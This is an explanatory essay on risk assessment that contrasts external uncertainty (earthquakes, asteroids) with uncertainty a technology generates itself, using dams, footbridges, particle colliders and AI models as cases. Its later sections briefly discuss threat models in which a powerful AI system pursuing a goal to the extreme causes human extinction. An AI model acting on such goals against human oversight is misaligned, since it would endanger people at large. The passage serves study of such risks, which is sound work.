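# Self-generated versus external uncertainty in assessing risks from a technology

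## The question and the terms it uses

Risk assessment means working out what harm something could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Anyone who assesses a technology has to deal with uncertainty from more than one source. External uncertainty concerns events that arise outside the technology and do not depend on its design or on decisions about it. Self-generated uncertainty arises because the technology exists. The technology may be new, people may react to it, or nobody may be able to explain how it works. Engineers have long handled external uncertainty with statistics and safety margins. It is less clear whether the same tools, with bigger numbers, are good enough for self-generated uncertainty. Companies and governments now face that problem when they decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

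A dam stands in a valley where an earthquake could happen. Its engineers know what it is made of and how each part carries load. They do not know when an earthquake will come or how strong it will be, and they cannot find out by changing the design.

A footbridge, by contrast, may sway because of the way people walk on it. Its designers can account for every cable and joint, but they also have to predict how a crowd will walk across it.

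The people who made an AI model can read all of the billions of numbers stored in it, but they still cannot say what it will do with a request that nobody has tried.

### Hazard and risk

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains a standard vocabulary for this field. UNDRR's *Definition* describes a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property or other harm. A hazard creates a risk only when something is both exposed and vulnerable to it. *Understanding disaster risk*, on UNDRR's PreventionWeb site, explains these two terms. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets in places that a hazard can reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to the hazard, such as weak masonry or poverty.

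PreventionWeb's *Hazard* page expresses risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. This is more a schema than a calculation, since the three factors have no obvious units. It correctly implies that there is no risk if any factor is zero, as when a violent earthquake strikes an empty desert and nobody is exposed.

An earthquake can endanger a town by causing a dam upstream to fail. UNDRR lists earthquakes as geological hazards and dam failures as technological ones, and notes that a natural event can set off a technological hazard. The town's exposure is its location in the valley below the dam, and its vulnerability might be a lack of warning sirens.

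People's decisions can change every factor in the product, and every factor can be uncertain. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) make both points in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, their guidance for authors at the UN's climate science panel. They warn that a study of flood risk that covers only the floods, and leaves out how society changes, could get even the direction of the trend wrong. When the danger comes from a response to climate change, such as a new technology, the three-part scheme does not generally apply, because a climatic event need not be driving the danger. Their core definition of risk, "the potential for adverse consequences", still applies, and it does not require anyone to put a number on the risk.

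The scheme is still useful for separating hazard from risk in AI. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), most published estimates of AI risk measure only what models can do, and a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with software tools) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That figure describes a hazard. The harm depends on who runs the agent, which computers they can reach and how fast the owners repair them, and defenders can use the same ability.

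### Ways of being uncertain

Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that more knowledge would not remove, like the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, like not knowing whether a die is fair, and learning more could in principle reduce it.

The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Research can establish the rate of false alarms, but whether one will happen today remains a matter of chance. The National Academies also point out that better information can increase uncertainty by revealing sources of it that nobody had recognised.

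Engineers attribute aleatory uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, and their simplest example shows how each affects an estimate. In it, a structure's strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. Both are normally distributed and vary independently, and the structure fails when load exceeds strength. The margin between them therefore averages 30, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. Failure requires the margin to fall more than about 2.8 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of 0.0027, about 1 in 370.

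The calculation so far covers only chance variation, but the engineer estimated those averages from limited data. If the true average strength is 45, the same calculation gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100. Li and colleagues conclude that an honest answer is a range or distribution of failure probabilities, because a single precise number does not show how much the engineer does not know.

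Earthquakes, the textbook external danger, involve plenty of ignorance as well as chance. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, separate treatment of the two is fundamental to the method of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, a US expert group, and much if not most of the effort in such an analysis goes into handling uncertainty. (Whether the two classes exist in the world at all is a matter of dispute: Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the label depend on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty.)

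Economists tend to distinguish instead between what people can measure and what they cannot. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are spread over a group of similar instances. An insurer of ten thousand houses faces risk in this sense because it can tell roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. Knight observed that a business can turn such losses into a fixed cost. He reserved "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group, such as a founder's bet that people will buy a product unlike any other. This usage conflicts with disaster research, where a danger can count as a risk without a number, so economists often write "Knightian uncertainty" for the unmeasurable sort.

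Knight wrote that knowledge varies in degree and that the practical problem may be how much of it people have, though he is sometimes read as dividing measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty sharply. He also held that when someone faces a single case, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because they estimate the odds and act on that estimate either way. The distinction matters when there are many cases to pool. Knight thought few sensible people treat any one case as wholly isolated, except when a decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. That exception seems relevant to technologies that could do very great harm in a single event.

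Deep uncertainty is broader still. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. A council planning a sea wall for the year 2100 may face all three, with competing models of the ice sheets, no agreed probabilities and a disagreement over whether to save the harbour or the marsh.

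### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means it can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or code, or operating a computer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers build a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers, and have it learn from examples instead of writing instructions for each of these tasks. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. Training sets these weights. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts them to improve its performance. The first stage runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer.

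An evaluation is a test in which people give a model tasks and record its outputs to find out what it can do and whether it might be dangerous. Performance on these tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky the model will be afterwards, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

An AI model's behaviour is hard to explain because nobody chose its individual weights. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but no one can point to a comparable line of code when a model summarises a financial document. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the type of data and the training algorithm,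 and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from these. Amodei calls the resulting lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

That is a strong historical claim, made by someone urging more research on interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The more basic claim, that we understand little of how models work inside, is widely shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes models' inner workings as poorly understood, and Touzet and colleagues write that developers lack a complete blueprint of a system's internal logic.

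### Three meanings of "self-generated"

The phrase can refer to a hazard's origin, such as whether it would exist without human activity. An earthquake can happen where nobody has built anything, but a dam has to be built before it can fail. UNDRR calls a hazard anthropogenic when human activities and choices cause it "entirely or predominantly", and socionatural when human and natural causes combine. The sociologist Anthony Giddens's concept of "manufactured risk" is also based on origin, though he adds that history gives little experience of such risks. Origin alone reveals little about how much people know about a risk. For example, an engineer with good data on a dam's strength and load can use the arithmetic above to estimate the chance that it fails, even though the dam is man-made.

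In another sense, uncertainty is self-generated when the probabilities depend on what people decide or how they react. The footbridge is an example. An engineer cannot first look up how people walk and then calculate how the bridge will move, because the movement may change how they walk. Natural hazards can involve the same dependence. A river may flood as often as before while the expected damage rises because families have moved onto the flood plain.

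The remaining meaning is opacity, which is when people cannot explain or predict a system's behaviour from what they know of its parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Unlike doubt about next year's earthquakes, this doubt concerned finished models, whose capabilities were already in the weights but which developers could not identify by inspecting them. Chance plays some part in a model's behaviour, since the same request can produce different answers, but Touzet and colleagues class the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic.

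They attribute only part of the uncertainty to opacity. They also list the lack of historical data, gaps in risk analysis and outside researchers' frequent lack of access to a model's weights. That lack of access comes from a company's secrecy, which the company could end at any time, whereas opacity in the sense used here would remain even if every file were open.

The three cases come out differently on each count:

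| Case | Did people make the hazard? | Do the odds depend on decisions or reactions? | Is the artefact opaque to its makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam and earthquake | The earthquake, no; a dam failure, yes | For the earthquake, no; for the damage, yes, through design and settlement | Largely no |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes, through the way people walk | Largely no; the crowd is the hard part |
| AI model | Yes | Yes, through training, safeguards and use | Yes |

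The AI model has a yes in every column, so the meanings are easy to confuse. A thought experiment separates them. If a finished model runs on a sealed computer, with a list of requests fixed in advance and nobody responding to the answers, human decisions and reactions no longer affect what happens, yet the makers still cannot say what the answers will be. The geological fault beneath the dam is hidden too, perhaps more thoroughly than any weight in a computer file, and nobody takes that as a sign that earthquakes need a special theory of uncertainty. So if opacity in an artefact is special, the reason has to be something more than ignorance.

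### Kind or degree

The question is whether uncertainty that a technology generates, in any of these three senses, differs in kind or only in degree from uncertainty about outside events.

The answer affects how assessors work. If the two cases differ only in degree, assessors can keep their methods and widen the range for the strength of the structure, demand a thicker wall or run more tests. If they differ in kind, some methods would stop working, or evidence good enough for a dam would be the wrong sort for the other case, however much of it there is.

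Severity and blame are separate from the kind of uncertainty a risk involves. A danger may deserve stricter rules because it could kill more people, or because a company that profits from a product should be accountable for it in a way that nobody is for an earthquake. Either reason could hold even if the uncertainty were ordinary.

Touzet and colleagues identify a possible difference in kind. They compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and found that each combines deterministic guarantees, which are meant to rule out unacceptable events, with probability estimates for the rest. They argue that the opacity of AI models is an obstacle to strong deterministic guarantees. If they are right, AI regulators lack a whole category of evidence that other regulators use, and a more cautious probability estimate will not replace it. A sceptic could reply that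 the gap will close as interpretability improves, which would make the difference one of degree. Even settling the question of opacity would not resolve the footbridge case, because its designers could have a complete blueprint and still be wrong about the crowd.

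## What the historical record can show about natural and human-made risks

Natural and human-made risks may differ in kind because people have centuries of earthquake records but no history to learn from when a technology is new. For at least one type of disaster, a simple calculation is enough to work out how much a given period of history rules out.

### External and manufactured risk

Giddens's *Risk and Responsibility* (1999) defined external risk as the risk of events that strike individuals unexpectedly, as if from outside, but happen often enough across a population "to be broadly predictable, and so insurable". This resembles Knight's example of an insurer with ten thousand houses. Giddens's examples come from the welfare state, which treated sickness, disablement and unemployment as "accidents of fate" and insured people against them collectively.

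Giddens defined manufactured risk as risk created by human development, especially by science and technology. It arises in new situations "for which history provides us with very little previous experience". His main example was BSE, a cattle disease. When he discussed it in a 1998 lecture, the risk from eating British beef appeared slight, but nobody could rule out an outbreak of related disease in people 5, 10 or 20 years later. He thought it typical of such risks that people even dispute whether they exist.

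External risk in this sense differs from natural risk because the definition combines where a danger comes from with how much experience people have of it. A danger can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. Unemployment results from human decisions, yet Giddens gives it as an example of an external risk. A large asteroid comes from nature, but insurers have no record of past claims for one.

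The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose idea of a "risk society" Giddens was developing, used three categories instead of two. *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* separates manufactured uncertainties from natural disasters, such as an asteroid strike, which people can attribute to God or nature, and from calculable risks, such as unemployment, which insurers can price. Society creates manufactured uncertainties through human decisions, so it cannot blame anything outside itself for them. It also imposes them on everyone at once, so no individual can opt out.

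Beck's description fits nuclear weapons well, and perhaps advanced AI. But neither he nor Giddens specified how much experience is enough for a danger to count as calculable. Since experience accumulates gradually, the difference between calculable and incalculable dangers may be one of degree rather than kind.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time that humans have survived to set an upper limit on the probability that natural causes will wipe out humanity in a given year. There are no past human extinctions from which to estimate this probability, and adding up the known dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would miss any that scientists have yet to discover. Humanity's survival time reflects every natural hazard, including the unknown ones.

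If extinction has the same chance of happening every year, at a rate μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so t = 200,000.

Next, we can find the extinction rates at which humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. The threshold is the μ for which e^(−μt) = 0.000001. This requires μt to be about 13.8, so μ is 13.8 divided by 200,000, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is an annual extinction probability of roughly 1 in 14,000.

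A less demanding standard gives a tighter limit. If we reject any rate that would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long, the limit is 1 in 87,000 per year. If we also start counting when the genus *Homo* emerged about 2 million years ago, it falls to 1 in 870,000.

The one-in-a-million figure is the probability that humans would have survived this long if the annual extinction rate were 1 in 14,000. The probability that the rate is that high also depends on what someone believed beforehand, but the evidence is strong enough to outweigh almost any such belief. Suppose someone starts out 99% sure that the annual rate is 1 in 14,000 and gives the other 1% to a negligible rate. After learning that humans have survived for 200,000 years, they should put the chance of the high rate at about 1 in 10,000.

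Other evidence also suggests that the natural risk of human extinction is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of the typical mammal extinction rate no higher than 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, far below the 1 in 14,000 limit. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more common, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but humans survived the biggest of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago.

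### The problem of survivorship

An obvious objection to all this is that people will always find that their own species has survived, because nobody would be here to check if it had died out. Thomas (2024) reports in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that several writers have concluded that history makes extinction look less likely than it is. The most extreme claim that Thomas quotes, from a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, is that "we should have no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

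Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by supposing that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step happens by chance, with the same probability each year, the limit rises only from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, even if the step would take billions of years on average.

To see why, suppose that natural disasters wipe out a species like ours once every 1,000 years on average, and that developing science typically takes a million years. Nearly all such species die out first. The few that do develop science do so unusually early, typically after only about 1,000 years. Our history is 200 times longer, which would still be very strange if the extinction rate were that high.

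The correction becomes large only if science cannot develop early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species able to study its extinction risk would find that it had survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate, so it could not estimate the rate from its survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That is a reasonable reply, although developing art is different from developing carbon dating, and the evidence comes from a single species.

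Thomas rejects the supposed bias, arguing that survival is itself evidence that the danger was low. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that if a woman lives through a worldwide calamity, her survival is some evidence that a large proportion of humanity survived too. If Thomas is right, the limit of 1 in 14,000 needs no correction.

### The same formula for a young technology

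The formula works for any record in which the feared event has not happened. The table applies it to humanity's record of surviving natural risks, to a technology that is 80 years old (about the age of nuclear weapons) and to one that is 2 years old. Each entry is the annual probability of extinction that would make the chance of surviving this long equal to the chance in the column heading.

| Length of record | Survival was a 1 in 10 chance | Survival was a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
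|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 80 years | 2.8% | 16% |
| 2 years | 68% | 99.9% |

Eighty years without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of several per cent a year, which few people would willingly accept. Two years without one rule out almost nothing, because even if a technology had a 50 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, there would be a 1 in 4 chance of surviving both years.

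A short record can't rule out a high risk, but it doesn't make one likely, so a technology's newness alone doesn't show that it is dangerous. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes a rule of thumb for estimating annual probability from a record without failures, which is to divide 1 by three times the number of years. For 77 years of nuclear weapons, the rule gives about 0.4%, a thousand times or more the figure for natural extinction. But it would also give a toaster model introduced two years ago a 1 in 6 chance per year of causing human extinction. We don't worry about toasters because we know how they work and can see no way for them to cause extinction.

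Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they need other evidence to argue this. They cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. They admit that such estimates are far more speculative.

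A technology can also build up a record quickly if many copies of it are in use. If 10,000 lifts of the same model run for two years, engineers gain 20,000 lift-years of experience. If no lift has fallen and the lifts fail independently, engineers can use the one-in-a-million standard to exclude an annual failure rate above about 1 in 1,400 per lift. The same arithmetic applies to software that passes its tests without a failure. So for harms that strike one machine at a time, Giddens's "very little previous experience" is often temporary, and the difference from external risk is one of degree. It is much harder to gain experience of a disaster that could happen only once.

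### Baum's objection to the natural record

The formula assumes the risk has stayed constant, or at least has not grown. Baum thinks this is wrong for nearly all natural hazards. The hazards may be about the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but they now strike a civilisation that depends on electricity, global trade and nuclear deterrence.

Solar storms are his clearest example. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often storms that strong occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. They must have happened hundreds of times in human history, and for nearly all of that time they did people almost no harm. Today one could damage power networks and satellites. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it to prepare for an attack.

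Small asteroids could be mistaken for a nuclear attack, because some explode with the force of a nuclear weapon. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an incoming object led to some kind of military reaction. Pandemic risk has also changed, because a disease that once killed off an isolated group, perhaps without leaving archaeological traces, could now spread by air travel.

Baum also objects to looking only at extinction. Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, and humanity's 200,000 years of survival provide little evidence about that risk, since civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years. He concludes that there is a case for abandoning the distinction between natural and human-made global catastrophes.

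Baum still accepts part of the original argument. He agrees that the long record makes it improbable that nature often produces disasters nobody could survive, such as a nearby exploding star, and that it provides some evidence about ice ages and large eruptions, since early humans lived through both. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had themselves restricted their limit to risks that have stayed constant or declined. They point out that anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous. Baum thinks modern conditions may have done something like this, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the result.

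A risk can be natural and still have a short relevant record. For solar storms, that record covers only the time that people have depended on power grids, which is little more than a century. A power failure after a solar storm therefore resembles a new technology more than an ice age in how well history has tested it. What the record can show depends less on whether people caused the danger than on how often similar enough events have happened under conditions close enough to today's.

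### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

By that standard, even a machine that nobody has switched on may have a record, if nature has already run the same experiment.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, accelerates protons to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Before it opened, some people feared the collisions could create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years.

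*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates how many of these natural collisions have occurred. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ sufficiently energetic cosmic rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth per second. Multiplying by the planet's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its planned life. The natural collisions on Earth are therefore equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes, and those across the visible universe to roughly 10³¹ programmes.

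Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the products of cosmic-ray and LHC collisions can move at different speeds. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be much slower, and the Earth's gravity could trap some of them. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence that the LHC is safe than the number of cosmic-ray collisions suggests.

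Giddings and Mangano examined this difference in detail in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They thought the scenario extremely unlikely. It requires extra dimensions of space that make gravity far stronger at tiny distances, and physicists expect any black hole that small to evaporate almost instantly. But they assumed for the sake of argument that such a black hole would not evaporate.

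If such a black hole had an electric charge, electrical forces would slow it down. The Earth would stop the lighter ones that cosmic rays produce and the Sun would stop the rest, so the survival of both is good evidence of safety. A black hole without a charge could escape from either. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even these.

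The rest of their argument depends on the distance at which gravity would return to its familiar, weak form. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two across), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If the distance is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, but astronomers see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so any distance that would put the Earth in danger is ruled out by the survival of these white dwarfs.

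Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. They assumed that such black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. They concluded that the black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Another advantage of white dwarfs as evidence is that people could still have evolved and noticed if these stars kept disappearing. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned that the Earth's survival is a biased sample, for the same reason as in the case of human extinction. They recommended looking at objects whose destruction would not have affected life here.

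A technology's human origin does not by itself deprive assessors of a record. The LHC was new and entirely man-made, yet its assessors had far more trials to draw on than any seismologist has. But the borrowed record covers only machines that are similar enough. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, recalculating how many black holes the new machine would make and how many the Earth would capture.

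### When the safety argument is wrong

The collider case depends on many steps of physics reasoning, any of which could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the chance of such an error can matter more than the risk the scientists calculated.

Suppose a report finds that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that the full probability is:

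P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. The true estimate is a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

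A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may underestimate how often scientists make mistakes. A study cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics may be more reliable, but physicists have made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

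Safety assurances about colliders have been faulty before. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The worry was that collisions might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. One team of physicists initially wrote that an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised it.

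Kent stresses that such a figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the actual risk may be far lower or even zero. But the limit still has to be low enough to reassure people. Another team's main limit, 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, allows for up to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people.

The safety report also relied on the survival of the Moon and stars without properly considering survivorship bias. Ord and colleagues note that the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and offered a new argument. They argued that if cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours, and they used the Earth's late formation to put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the new argument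 also contained a fundamental error. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence about the rate.

We therefore shouldn't take extremely small probabilities at face value, although none of this means that the collider was dangerous. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the LHC. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the reasoning behind this figure is flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times larger than Mangano's figure.

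The weak point in the method is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. Nobody knows this probability, and estimates of it depend almost entirely on what one assumes. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist might reply that a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and that most possible errors in the white dwarf calculation would leave the Earth safe. Both points seem partly right, and the formula does not determine which value to use.

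Independent arguments help more than refining a single one, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for taking this approach to the risk of black holes from particle colliders. Such black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth or the Sun would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and both have survived. If they lose their charge, white dwarfs are dense enough to have stopped them, and old white dwarfs still exist.

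The same correction applies to natural hazards, since people can also misjudge the risk from asteroids. But seismologists can check their theories against thousands of small earthquakes, and Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check against smaller, more common disasters. A flaw can go unnoticed for longer when there are no smaller disasters to compare with.

### Is there a natural stand-in for AI?

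Cosmic rays were useful because physicists could count them, correct for the difference in speed and look for damage to the stars. Tegmark and Bostrom's basic condition is that nature must produce events equivalent to the experiment more often than people do. It is hard to find anything that meets this condition for trained AI models.

The brain is the most natural candidate for a precedent to AI. Evolution has produced a huge number of animals that learn from experience, and life on Earth has continued. But no animal learns from trillions of words of text, and nobody can copy an animal's brain onto 10,000 computers overnight. Humans are the only animals whose general abilities are close to the ones that worry people, so we have a sample of one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. Both this history and the many harmless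 animals are weak evidence about AI, because animals evolved by competing for food and territory, while developers train models in a completely different way.

Tegmark and Bostrom's list of possible cosmic catastrophes includes "a hostile space-colonizing robot race". If other civilisations often built dangerous AI, perhaps some of it would have reached us by now. But nobody knows whether other civilisations exist. Physicists could estimate that the LHC's experiment had already occurred naturally 10³¹ times, whereas the number of trials for alien AI may be zero. If it is, the absence of alien AI is no evidence that AI is safe.

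Natural events may resemble some of the harm an AI model could cause, even if nothing in nature is comparable to the model itself. If someone used AI to create a pathogen, records of natural epidemics would help health officials predict how it might spread. Baum cites an estimate that a pandemic killing at least 0.1% of the world's population has a 1.6% chance of starting in any given year. Records of natural epidemics don't show how likely a model is to help someone make the pathogen.

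Researchers can also build artificial stand-ins, such as simplified models of a powerful AI system pursuing a goal. As with the speed of cosmic rays, the simplified case may lack the feature that makes the real one dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the claim that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction, and sets out properties a model must have before we can use it to evaluate that claim. Earlier AI systems are a more realistic comparison, but a much more capable successor may fall outside the range they cover, as the proposed collider fell outside the range of the LHC analysis.

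Without a record or a stand-in, people have to rely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this makes AI different only in degree from older engineering problems. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and risk assessors routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts. The paper adds that the probabilities people propose for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If so, the correction that Ord and colleagues propose matters less here, since it makes a big difference only to very small numbers. It would matter again if a developer claimed that its model had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

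The comparison with *Challenger* is statistically fair, but the shuttle's engineers had seen damage to rubber seals on earlier flights and could explain why cold weather would make the seals more likely to fail. Someone estimating the risk from an AI model usually cannot identify a comparable part of the model or explain what would make it fail.

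## Risks that change with decisions and reactions

A long record or an expert's judgement gives the odds of a disaster under particular conditions, which people's decisions can change. Better brakes, for example, make a crash less likely. Uncertainty is decision-dependent when the decision-maker's actions affect either the probabilities or the time at which people learn the truth. Other people can change the odds too, whether they are pedestrians on a swaying bridge, investors in a falling market or terrorists looking for a weak target.

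### Two ways a decision can affect uncertainty

Stochastic programming is a branch of mathematics for choosing a plan when some of the quantities involved are random. The planner lists the possible scenarios, gives each a probability and looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s, and c(x, s) is what plan x costs in that scenario, the expected cost of the plan is:

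Σ p(s) × c(x, s)

Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff (1998) point out that the standard method assumes p(s) is the same for every plan. The assumption is reasonable for a farmer deciding what to plant, because sowing wheat doesn't change the chance of rain. They write that the problem becomes significantly harder to solve when the assumption fails.

A decision can change the probabilities of different scenarios, or it can change when the planner finds out which scenario is true. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to a 2006 paper by the chemical engineers Goel and Grossmann. *Solution approaches to stochastic programming problems* (2018) gives an example of each. Spending more on protecting a facility makes it less likely to fail in a disaster. A company that starts a clinical trial earlier will learn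 the result earlier, but the start date doesn't affect whether the drug works.

*A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) treats as a separate type the uncertainty that arises when decisions determine which uncertain quantities exist at all. If nobody builds a reactor, for example, there is no failure rate to estimate. This type closely fits the idea of self-generated uncertainty. People can avoid it entirely by not building the technology, an option they don't have with earthquakes, but going without the technology may expose them to other risks.

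### Why safeguards can look like a waste of money

Someone who overlooks the effect of a decision on the probabilities can reject a good safeguard with an argument that seems airtight. Suppose that safeguards for a machine cost 10 and an accident costs 1,000. The total losses are:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 1,010 | 10 |
| Without safeguards | 1,000 | 0 |

Safeguards can be worth paying for because they can make an accident less likely. Going without them is cheaper by 10 whether or not there is an accident, but comparing costs this way ignores the change in likelihood. The same comparison would imply that nobody should service the brakes on a car.

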